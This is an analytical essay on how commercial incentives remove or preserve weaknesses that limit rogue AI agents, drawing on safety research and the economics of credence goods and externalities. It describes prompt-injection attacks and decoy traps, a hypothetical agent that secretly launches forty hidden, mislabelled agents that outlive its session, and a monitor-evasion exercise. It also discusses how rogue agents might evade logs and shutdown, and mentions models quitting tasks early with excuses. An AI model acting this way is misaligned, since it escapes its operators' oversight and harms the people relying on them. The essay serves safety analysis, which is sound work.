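# Which weaknesses of AI agents markets fix, and which limits on rogue agents they leave in place

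## What AI agents gain from being software, and what holds them back

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a task, which it carries out over many steps with little human input. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The text it produces can direct tools to run commands on a computer, search the web or edit files. Developers have built agents for research, software engineering, robot control and customer service, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment initiated by a group of governments.

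AI agents are software, so unlike human workers, they can run at all hours, and anyone with the hardware can copy them. Some writers on AI safety think these advantages alone could make agents dangerous if the agents turned against the people who run them. But present agents also have weaknesses that offset some of these advantages. One argument about AI risk is that customers pay for agents that make fewer mistakes, but have much less reason to pay to remove a weakness that only hinders a misbehaving agent.

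### A model in a loop

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this loop step by step for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

A user types a request, for example to add a diagram to a project's documentation. A program on the user's machine, called the harness, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the folder in use, and sends all of it to OpenAI's servers. The model there replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints the contents of a file. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the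 model replies with a message for the user, who then takes over again.

The model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Codex sends the full history every time, partly because some customers have contracts under which OpenAI may not store their data. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The hundredth call then carries 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together carry about five million, since the total grows with the square of the number of steps. (The servers can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of the text has not changed, so the cost of running the model grows much more slowly than that.)

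The model's context window limits this growth. The window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, including both input and output. When a conversation gets close to the limit, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter stand-in. The model loses any details the stand-in omits unless the harness has stored them elsewhere. Anthropic's engineers report that models recall information less accurately as the window fills, even below the limit.

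Permissions limit what an agent may do. The model's instructions in the Codex harness specify which folders it may change, whether it has network access and when it must ask the user first. Codex runs its own commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on the machine. Tools from other suppliers are not confined by this sandbox, so those suppliers have to build in their own limits.

In Codex, the harness can run on the user's laptop. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service in which the company hosts the harness as well. The design consists of the harness, a sandbox where the agent's code runs, and the session, a log of everything that has happened. The system can add to the log but does not delete from it. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and carries on from the last event. Passwords and access tokens stay in a vault outside the sandbox. When the agent needs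 an outside service, a separate program fetches the right credential and makes the call, so the agent never holds the credential. Anthropic's engineers kept credentials away from the agent because, in their earlier design, an attacker who slipped instructions into something the agent read could have made it hand over its access tokens, then used them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task. A provider can run many instances of one model at once, and each works only from its own context. An instance ends when its session ends, and the next one starts "with no memory of what came before", according to an Anthropic post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*.

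### Copies, speed and shared skills

AI agents gain an advantage from copying because training a model costs far more than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a model, arriving around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely can do and is no cleverer than that. Using cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train the model could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money and rent more machines, so their number could grow.

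Earlier writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, thought the danger would come from an intelligence far beyond the human level. Karnofsky claims that large numbers would be enough, and that people would be in serious trouble if a population of that size, with the skills of well-paid engineers and traders, coordinated to take power from them. The essay sets aside why agents would want to do this. It also assumes that they can do any remote job, including long and messy ones, and can act together.

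Copies of an AI already work together, though on a much smaller scale than in Karnofsky's population. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a project in which parallel instances of Claude worked through about 2,000 sessions to build a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, that could handle the Linux kernel. Extra copies help less with some tasks. The same tutorial describes building a program that predicts what the afterglow of the Big Bang should look like. The program's parts depend on one another so closely that a small error in one subtly changes the next, so a single agent working in sequence suited the task better than many working in parallel. That agent produced a working version within a few days, though not one fit for production use. According to the tutorial, work of this kind can compress months or even years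 of a researcher's time.

Agents do not need sleep, and the tutorial counts every night without a session as lost progress. In practice, though, models sometimes stop partway through a long task and give an excuse, such as that it is getting late. Engineers handle this with a simple loop that sends the agent back to work with a prompt asking whether it has really finished.

A developer trains a model once and every copy has the resulting skills, whereas a hospital that wants a second surgeon has to find another person who has spent years in training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI system could also copy itself to any number of computers within its reach and then pool the experience of all the copies. In a later piece, he points out that machines can exchange trillions of model parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned,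 while people talking to each other manage a few bits per second. But when one copy of today's agents learns something useful on the job, the others don't automatically learn it too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes this inability to keep learning after training as one of the biggest obstacles to truly general-purpose models.

Bengio and Karnofsky draw different conclusions from the same advantages. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argues that a machine with human-level learning ability would surpass human intelligence through copying and pooled experience, and that this superiority would make it dangerous. His later *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* is closer to Karnofsky's view. There he argues that an AI could do catastrophic harm without beating people at everything. Skill with language might be enough if it let the AI manipulate people or pay them to act on its behalf,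 and organized criminals might take the money without knowing who their employer was.

### Seven weaknesses

An agent that pays criminals needs money, and Karnofsky's population needs to coordinate without anyone switching it off. Present agents are poorly placed for either. No single text sets out everything that holds them back, but engineers' accounts and safety research together yield seven weaknesses:

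- Agents make errors, and in a project of many steps a simple one can derail the rest, as Bengio and colleagues observe.
- They forget, because the context window is finite and a new session has only the notes that an earlier one left behind.
- An agent has no money or accounts of its own, only the access that its operator lends it.
- Instances are separate, so a thousand copies of a model know nothing of each other's work beyond what the software around them passes along.
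- The systems that run agents commonly log their actions, and people can go through the log afterwards.
- On hard tasks the most advanced models of early 2026 relied on reasoning in ordinary language, which people and other programs can read, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.
- Unless the developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, the model runs on servers that the provider controls and can shut off.

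Some of these weaknesses reduce the value of a particular advantage. Forgetting makes tireless work less valuable, because if an agent's notes leave out what has already failed, later sessions repeat the same mistakes. This is why Anthropic's tutorial ranks failed approaches as the most important entries in an agent's progress file. Separation makes copying less valuable, since someone has to divide the work and combine the results.

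The weaknesses also reinforce each other. Karnofsky considers the objection that people could turn off the servers, and grants that this would make things harder for hostile agents. But his Cold Takes essay suggests that agents might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or occupy a company's own machines while pretending to do useful work. Renting servers takes money, and agents have none of their own. The pretense would have to be consistent with the logs, and many instances would have to coordinate it without an obvious way to communicate. So the argument that shutdown is no great obstacle holds only if several other weaknesses are already gone.

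Some of these weaknesses may disappear quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, the problem was gone and the resets were unnecessary.

### Rogue agents and rogue deployments

A rogue agent pursues goals that its developer and operator have not authorized and would stop it from pursuing if they knew. Those goals can be quite small, whereas in Bengio's essay a "potentially rogue AI" is an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity.

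Suppose a software company leaves an agent running overnight to repair some failing tests, with permission to start jobs on the company's computers. The agent repairs the tests, but it also starts forty more agents, labels them as routine test runs and tells them to find a way to keep running after the project closes. In the morning the engineer sees that the tests pass and ends the session, but the forty agents continue. The overnight agent has gone rogue, because nobody asked for those forty agents and the engineer would have stopped them. Deleting the wrong folder by mistake might have been expensive, but it would not have been a rogue act.

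The forty agents are a rogue deployment, which METR defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a minimal one in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines the term more broadly, as any running of a model without the developer's safety measures. That includes an AI that hacks its data centre and runs itself in secret, an AI that copies itself to servers nobody monitors, and a thief who steals a model and runs it elsewhere. METR's definition fits the theft badly, because the thief knows the model is running, but it is more useful for asking what agents might do on their own.

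All seven weaknesses hinder the forty agents. They have to avoid breaking anything that would lead an engineer to investigate, and they have to keep track of their purpose from one session to the next. They need a way to coordinate and, before long, a way to pay for computers. Their actions are logged, their reasoning may be readable, and every call they make to the model passes through the provider's servers.

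The agent that started them was a product, though, and its makers are working to improve it. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), a business that puts an agent to work needs somewhere to run its code, credentials to reach the business's data, sessions that people can observe, and infrastructure that grows with use. Credentials give the agent some of the access it lacked, while observable sessions make it easier to watch. Commerce, it seems, can remove some limits on agents while strengthening others. We should therefore ask of each weakness whether, once companies sell agents as products, someone pays to remove it, nobody bothers to fix it, or someone pays to keep it.

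## Two kinds of weakness, and the cases that are both

Whether anyone pays to fix a weakness depends on how much trouble it causes the people who buy agents. A weakness is customer-visible if it causes paying users trouble they notice, such as an afternoon spent checking a report for invented figures. A weakness's backstop value is how much it hinders a rogue agent, and the higher that value, the more dangerous the weakness is to fix. The argument about markets mostly concerns safety-backstop weaknesses, which have backstop value but cause customers little or no trouble.

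A weakness is customer-visible if a customer would pay to have it fixed, and safety-backstop if fixing it would help an agent acting against its operators. A weakness can meet either condition without the other, or meet both or neither.

| | Fixing it would help a rogue agent | Fixing it would make no difference to a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customers would pay for the fix | Unreliability | Clumsy formatting |
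| Customers would not pay for the fix | Dependence on a watched server, for many customers | An unused quirk |

Customers want reliable agents. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that an AI conducted with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 26.7% of them, while 6.7% raised existential risk, a category that includes AI becoming uncontrollable. A separate count found that 37% discussed unreliability as a harm somewhere in the interview, and about four in five of those had experienced it themselves. Nobody asked these users what they would pay for, so the figures are only a rough guide to demand, but a fix is easier to sell to buyers who have recently had the problem.

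METR found that agents in early 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. The agents were also significantly weaker at work that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting an adversary's actions. Some of that weakness is ordinary unreliability, which customers are paying to reduce, and a rogue agent would benefit from the same improvement.

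Clumsy formatting is different. If an agent mangles every table it pastes into a slide deck, a supplier who fixes this might win some business, but rogue agents passing notes to each other have little use for tidy tables. (They would have some use for them if they were forging invoices. Backstop value is a matter of degree.)

Most customers reach a model over the internet and have no particular reason to mind that it runs on the provider's machines. This is a problem for a rogue agent, because the provider can inspect its traffic and cut it off. Where customers don't mind it, dependence on a server the provider monitors is therefore a safety-backstop weakness.

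A model's quirks can help limit rogue agents, even when no customer will pay to fix them and it is hard to imagine a plot that depends on them. An example of a quirk this minor is picking 37 far too often when asked for a random number between 1 and 100. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services built to attract attacking agents. One kind releases passwords only after the visitor writes a short record of a change to the system, and different models word these records differently. Using the wording together with any model name the agent gave, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When they told agents to hide their identity, the names became useless, but the wording still gave evidence of which model had produced it, which can help an investigator trace an attack.

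### When customers pay to keep a limit

A customer who won't pay to remove a limit may not care about it, but some customers want the limit and will pay to have it.

Microsoft (2026) describes Agent 365, which went on general sale that May, as a way for companies to observe, govern and secure their agents. Its network controls can restrict agents to approved websites. It costs $15 per user per month when bought on its own. Some limits come with a larger purchase. According to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), a Microsoft cloud subscription already includes audit logs of what agents do.

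Commerce therefore removes a weakness when somebody pays for a repair that works, and preserves it when nobody pays to remove it. It entrenches the weakness when somebody pays to keep it or has built something that depends on it.

The difference between preserving and entrenching matters when something else changes. A model's habits of phrasing are only preserved, so the next round of training may alter them by accident and no customer will object. An audit log, which records who or what took each action and when, is entrenched once a company's auditors rely on it. If a new version of the agent stopped writing to the log, the auditors would complain and the supplier would probably have to restore the logging. But the auditors would defend only the record they need, which may leave out much of what someone would need to catch an agent that was hiding something.

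### One repair can remove both

Some weaknesses are both customer-visible and safety backstops, so a repair that helps customers also removes an obstacle to rogue agents. The best example is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads and the agent follows them.

Customers have good reason to hate prompt injection. Hidden text on a web page can make an agent share a user's emails or drain a bank account, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers, that was disguised as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It contained instructions for the reader's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside site. The attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

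Defenders can use the same trick against an attacking agent. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) set up a fake file server that let anyone log in. When an attacking agent logged in, the server's reply included instructions, invisible to a human reader, that led the agent to run a command giving the defenders control of the agent's own machine. Their system was more than 95% effective against agents running on models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a defense could be useful against a rogue agent because the defender doesn't need access to the server where the agent runs or to know who started it.

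Developers have since made injection much harder, although Fortune reported that OpenAI still called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in December 2025. The following July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted test results in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.0% against the newer Opus 5, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so progress has been uneven. When Opus 5 worked as a browser agent, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

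Defenders who want to trick attacking agents now have a harder time too. Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, tested eight agents built to break into websites, running each on two models, three times per model. A decoy page told the agent that it needed an API key, the password a program uses for a paid service, to get the agent to hand over its own. The trap captured a key in 9 of 48 runs. The three agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave up no keys in 18 runs. All nine captured keys came from two agents running on DeepSeek's V4 models, six of them in runs with Flash, the less capable version. No agent ran on both Claude and DeepSeek, so the totals alone can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it, but the records of individual runs show that the Claude models recognized the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused.

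Another agent, Strix, kept its key for a different reason, which is that its tools ran in a sandbox that could not reach it. Strix could not have revealed the key even if the decoy had fooled the model. OpenAI protects ChatGPT in much the same two ways. Most of the attacks it knows of fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. In case an attack does fool the model, OpenAI also uses a check that looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

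These two repairs affect a rogue agent differently. A model trained to refuse planted instructions will probably refuse them wherever it runs, including on machines a rogue agent has rented. But a check on outgoing data restrains an agent whether an outsider has fooled it or it has gone rogue on its own, at least until it escapes the software that does the checking. Customers who rely more on containment, such as these checks, to deal with injection therefore lose less of the protection that a model's susceptibility to injection provides against rogue agents.

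Fixing prompt injection also removes one way for agents to go rogue, because an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden text is pursuing ends that its developer and operator have not authorized. Customers face that problem today, while defenders would need injection only in the rarer event of an attack by a rogue agent. The fix may well be worth making, even though defenders would lose a tool against such agents.

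Defenders can still use decoys that don't rely on injected instructions. Pasquini and colleagues designed the Shibboleth decoys to work this way. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study each web application and plan decoys for it, such as fake pages and passwords. Any visitor who fell for a decoy was sent from then on to an isolated copy of the site. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real sites without the decoys and 5 with them. The researchers had developed the decoys on these same tasks, which probably makes them look more effective than they are, but a second attacking system went from 15 break-ins to none on 20 new tasks. An agent that refuses injected instructions can therefore still be fooled by a fake site. Most customers presumably have less reason to pay for a fix to this weakness, because their agents seldom meet a fake website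 built to trap them.

High running costs are also a weakness for both customers and rogue agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model matches or beats Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. A customer can get roughly twice as much of this work from the same budget, and so can a rogue agent that pays for its own computers. Lower costs also weaken another trap in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, which kept an attacking agent going in circles and fed it as much text as possible to run up its bill. A rogue agent on stolen computers avoids the bill, but whoever receives it may notice that it is unusually high.

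Slow responses are a mixed case. Someone speaking to an agent on the phone will pay for speed, while someone who leaves it a job overnight may not notice how fast it works. Slowness handicaps a rogue agent because it gives people time to step in. Microsoft warns that agents can work much faster than people, and that a helpful task can turn into a data leak within seconds. But customers want some delays, such as a pause for a person's approval before the agent sends money. A faster model still has to wait for that approval, but it gets more done before it reaches that point.

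### One weakness, several customers

The simple division also fails when one customer notices a weakness and another doesn't. A hospital, a hobbyist and an army might all use the same model on the same provider's servers.

The hospital may worry about patients' records leaving the building, but it doesn't need to move the model if a contract on how the provider handles the data settles that worry. The hobbyist probably finds the server convenient, because otherwise they would have to buy and look after a powerful computer. A foreign supplier could read the army's plans or switch off the service during a war, and the army might spend a great deal to avoid that. So the same dependence is a safety-backstop weakness when the customer is the hobbyist and a customer-visible one when the customer is the army.

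An agent that leaves the provider's servers may still be watched. An army will probably watch its own machines closely, perhaps more closely than the provider did, while a hobbyist may run an agent on a computer that nobody watches. The army, which has the most to spend on leaving, may therefore give up less backstop value than the hobbyist. But if the army pays for a version that can run anywhere, and the supplier then offers it to everyone, the hobbyist can use it too.

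Even within a single company, employees may want to get around limits on agents that the IT department pays to enforce. Microsoft reports that employees install agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code on their own devices, where many run outside the company's controls. It also sells IT departments tools to find such agents and, in OpenClaw's case, to block common ways of running them. Individual users disagree too. In Anthropic's interviews, 21.9% of participants worried about losing human autonomy, which includes AI making decisions without oversight, while 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted.

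Whether a customer would pay therefore depends on the customer, and sometimes on the department. A weakness can disappear from the products one group buys but remain in those another group uses.

### A perfect worker under observation

The simple version of the argument predicts that markets will fix the weaknesses customers complain about and leave alone the ones that serve as a safety backstop. An agent that fully fit this prediction would do every paid task perfectly, never losing track of a project or making a mistake that a customer would notice. It still couldn't act unobserved, because it would run only on its provider's servers and everything it did would go into a log it couldn't alter. How dangerous would this agent be?

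An agent that is watched would be less dangerous than the same agent unwatched, since it would struggle to build up a hidden population of copies over several months. But people may see a harmful act too late to stop it. If the agent sends a customer database to an outside address at three in the morning and an engineer reads the log at nine, the data has already been stolen. Other harmful acts might look like good work. If asked to choose a supplier, the agent could recommend one whose systems it knows how to exploit, and give sound commercial reasons for the choice. An engineer who read the recommendation in the log might have no way to tell that anything was wrong with it.

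Customers also pay for many of the skills that a rogue agent would want. Companies hire people to break into their networks and report the holes, and they hire others to persuade or negotiate. An agent that is perfect at every paid task is perfect at these too. If it still cannot escape observation, the logs and servers must be secure enough to stop an expert.

METR ran a similar test with a person in the agent's place. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. So a record of the perfect worker's actions might not be enough, and its operators would have a much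 better chance of stopping it if they could also read its plans.

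## Why markets fix some weaknesses and leave others

Tools that let an operator read an agent's plans cost money to build, and a company that sells agents will usually build them only if somebody pays. The argument about markets tries to predict which limits on agents attract that money. It has four steps:

1. Firms pay for a repair when buyers notice the weakness and value the fix.
2. Most of the benefit of hindering a rogue agent goes to third parties, who neither sell the agent nor buy it.
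3. Firms therefore supply fewer limits on rogue agents than would be worth having if everybody's interests counted.
4. When a profitable repair happens to remove such a limit, the firm does not count the loss as a cost.

Economists developed most of this reasoning by studying things like used cars, canned fish and cash machines. Bengio and colleagues apply it to AI, arguing that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace. Extending it to rogue agents is an inference, as is the claim about profitable repairs.

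### What buyers can find out

Buyers can reward a quality only if they can detect it, and economists classify qualities by when buyers can do so. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates a distinction from a 1970 paper between search qualities, which buyers can check before they pay, such as the style of a dress, and experience qualities, which they discover afterwards, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. For instance, buyers can't tell from the taste whether fishers caught the tuna with methods that spare dolphins, an example from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), *The Economics of Credence Goods*.

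An AI agent has qualities of all three kinds. Customers can compare prices and context windows before they sign up. They find out that an agent is forgetful while using it, for example when it tries something in the second week of a project that already failed in the first. But they may never find out whether an agent's log would reveal that it was deceiving them, because a log with nothing alarming in it could come from an honest agent or from one that hides its deception well.

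Nelson argues that buyers influence experience qualities mainly by choosing whether to buy again. A company that sells a forgetful agent therefore has a strong reason to improve the agent's memory before contracts come up for renewal. It has much less reason to improve a log whose defects no customer will discover.

Sellers of a better product can even lose out. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, buyers realize only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000.

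Suppose one developer spends heavily on logs that are hard to falsify, while a competitor only advertises them. Customers who can't tell the difference will pay both the same, leaving the careful developer with higher costs. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore described the same problem in ordinary software. In a paper quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), they wrote that most users cannot tell good security from bad, "so developers are not compensated for efforts ...".

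A developer does have a reputation to protect. If one of its agents secretly started forty others and the story got out, customers might leave. Akerlof lists brand names among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, because a disappointed buyer can avoid the brand in future. (Guarantees and professional licenses are others.)

Experiments suggest that reputation works better for some goods than others. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 participants trade in a laboratory market that resembled car repair. Each buyer needed either a cheap treatment or an expensive one, and only the seller knew which. A dishonest seller could supply the cheap treatment to someone who needed the expensive one, or supply the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. The experimenters varied whether sellers had to supply a sufficient treatment and whether they had to charge for the treatment they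 supplied. They also varied whether buyers could recognize sellers from earlier trades and whether buyers could choose among several sellers.

Market efficiency depended crucially on liability, the requirement that sellers supply a sufficient treatment. Reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were also liable. Both reputation and competition had helped in earlier experiments on experience goods, which Dulleck and colleagues review. For credence goods, the theoretical model in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) also suggests that competition isn't enough, since it has no equilibrium without fraud.

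Reputation probably matters more in the AI industry than it did in the laboratory, where buyers knew how a seller had treated them but not how it had treated others. But a developer's reputation suffers only from the rogue agents that people find out about. Developers therefore have good reason to prevent a dramatic failure, but less reason to pay for tools that would reveal more of the failures that are hard to notice.

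### Who bears the harm

Suppose a trusted laboratory tested every agent and published a score for how easily people could detect and stop it if it went rogue. Customers would then have the information they lacked, but they might still not pay more for a better score, because most of the benefit would go to strangers. Some shoppers pay extra for dolphin-safe tuna because they care about dolphins, but a company buying an agent to process invoices would have to justify the extra cost to its finance department.

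An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Anderson's example is from early 2000, when attackers flooded well-known websites with traffic from large numbers of hijacked computers. The economist Hal Varian observed that computer owners might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those machines being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

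As members of the public, customers would also benefit from a world with fewer rogue agents, but each gets only a tiny share of that benefit from their own purchase. Anderson compares the flooding attacks to a village common where a hundred peasants graze sheep. A peasant who adds a sheep gets almost the full benefit, while the other ninety-nine each lose a little grazing, so everyone adds sheep until the grass is gone.

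The table shows how this affects three decisions by a firm that sells agents. The figures are invented, and the amount buyers pay represents what the change is worth to them.

| Change | Cost to the firm | Buyers pay | Effect on outsiders | Firm's profit | Net effect on everyone | Does it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix forgetfulness | 10 | 50 | −60 | +40 | −20 | Yes |
| Add a limit useful only to outsiders | 10 | 0 | +60 | −10 | +50 | No |
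| Add logging | 10 | 30 | +60 | +20 | +80 | Yes, in the form buyers want |

Outsiders lose 60 from the memory repair because it makes a rogue agent more dangerous, but the firm goes ahead because it makes 40. If outsiders lost only 30, the repair would be worth making, with a net benefit of 10, and the firm would still make 40. Since the firm's profit is the same in both cases, it doesn't show whether better memory is good or bad overall.

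The firm adds logging because buyers want it, and outsiders happen to benefit too. Suppose a fuller record, which would help investigators catch an agent hiding something, costs another 5 and is worth another 20 to outsiders but nothing to buyers. The firm leaves it out because buyers won't pay more for it.

But developers also use their own agents heavily, and an agent that went rogue inside an AI company could steal its models or sabotage its research. The company would bear some of that harm itself, so it has the same reason to prevent it as Varian's computer owner with $100 to spend. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is an imperfect example.

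This self-interest is probably the best commercial reason to expect some safety backstops to survive. But it protects the developer's own systems much better than anyone else's. A monitor that watches agents on a company's internal network does little about an agent on a customer's laptop or a rented server. A developer that relies on its own agents also benefits when they remember more and make fewer errors, which adds to the demand for fixing those weaknesses.

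The people who run AI companies may also want to prevent disasters even when doing so isn't profitable. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. They also cite a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

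### Making firms pay for the harm

If outsiders could recover their losses from the firm, the firm would have to count those losses in its decisions. In the invented example, paying outsiders 60 for their losses from the memory repair would turn the firm's profit of 40 into a loss of 20, so it would drop the repair. If outsiders lost only 30, the firm would still make a profit of 10 after paying them, and it would go ahead with the repair, as it should.

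Making banks liable for cash machine fraud can lead them to prevent it more effectively. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, Anderson reports, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

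Responsibility for harm from an AI system can be much harder to assign than responsibility for a disputed withdrawal, where the bank and the customer are both known. According to Bengio and colleagues, the harm may be difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and the developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user may all share responsibility. A rogue agent would also have its own reasons to hide where it came from.

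Liability has less effect when harm is hard to trace, even if the law is strict. If victims can identify the responsible firm in only one case out of four, the expected charge for the memory repair falls from 60 to 15, and the firm makes 25 by going ahead. Liability is also limited because a firm can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, making it ten times worse doesn't increase what the developer expects to pay. Liability will therefore probably work better for leaked customer records than for the catastrophes people fear most from rogue agents.

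Insurance could help with some of this. An insurer that covered AI developers might inspect their agents and charge less for those with good monitoring, which would give developers a financial reason to add limits that customers ignore. Anderson mentions laboratories where the insurance industry tests equipment for its member companies. Those insurers have good reason to want the tests done properly, because they pay when the equipment fails.

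But liability insurance covers only what the developer would otherwise have to pay. An insurer has no more reason than the developer to worry about harm that nobody can trace, or about losses beyond the policy's limit. It would also have to set a price with little experience of disasters caused by rogue agents.

A further problem is that developers know more about their own agents than an insurer does. Akerlof describes the same problem in American medical insurance. When premiums rise, the healthiest people are the first to decide a policy isn't worth the money. Those who remain are more expensive to insure, so premiums have to rise again. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65, who were the most likely to need it. Similarly, the most careful AI developers might find the standard premium too high and go without insurance,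 unless they could prove to the insurer how careful they were.

### Safety spending in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition reduces some harms from AI, even though it puts every company under pressure to cut costs. The paper models a provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. In its main example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it might give a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking and damage the agency's reputation.

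The decisions come in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm negotiates its own fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *N* is the effective number of safety examples in the training data. The second term is the extra cost from accidents that more training would prevent. Its scale is set by *b*, and β determines how quickly it falls as *N* grows. If β is 1, doubling *N* halves the extra cost.

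Both the provider and the firm contribute to *N*, which equals *k* + *n*^ρ. The firm's *k* examples count in full because they come from its own line of work. The provider's *n* examples are more general and count for less, since ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own. But the provider collects them only once, and every firm benefits.

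Each firm has a target for *N* and adds whatever training it needs to reach it. The target is higher when accidents cost the firm more and lower when training examples are expensive. Competition also raises it, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Each firm ignores its rivals' losses, so they all spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. With five firms, β equal to 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, the target under Tsoy's formulas is about 1.5 times the level that would maximize joint profit. The best level is higher if consumers' gains from cheaper production also count, and with the same products, competition pushes the target above that level only if there are at least eight firms.

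The provider is the one that may spend too little. In the basic version of the economic model, it pays nothing when an accident happens, but it still benefits from safety because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. It has to share this gain with the firms, though, because it trains the AI model before negotiating and each firm bargains only over its own fee. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power and ρ is again one half. As long as the firms are still adding training of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximize the industry's profit. The firms would gain as a group by paying for more examples, but they can't arrange this because each negotiates separately.

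The final product may still be just as safe, because firms that top up the training reach the same target whatever the provider does. The waste is that many firms pay for work the provider could have done once. But if the best plan would have been for the provider to go beyond the firms' target, its customers may also end up with a less safe product.

Tsoy then considers a regulator that can enforce its rules perfectly. A minimum safety standard for the firms' finished products makes them safer if it is higher than the firms' own target, and otherwise changes nothing. Audits that force the provider to do more training never reduce overall safety, but firms may respond by doing less training themselves, so overall safety rises only if the required training takes the model past the firms' target. Fines for accidents raise the target directly. All these measures can reduce profits, and if the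 rules are too strict, firms may give up the AI model or the provider may leave the market.

Subsidies increase both safety spending and profits, and taxpayers fund them. Their effect depends on who receives them. When firms are adding to the provider's training, paying the provider to do more of it mainly shifts work from the firms to the provider. Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes even less, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

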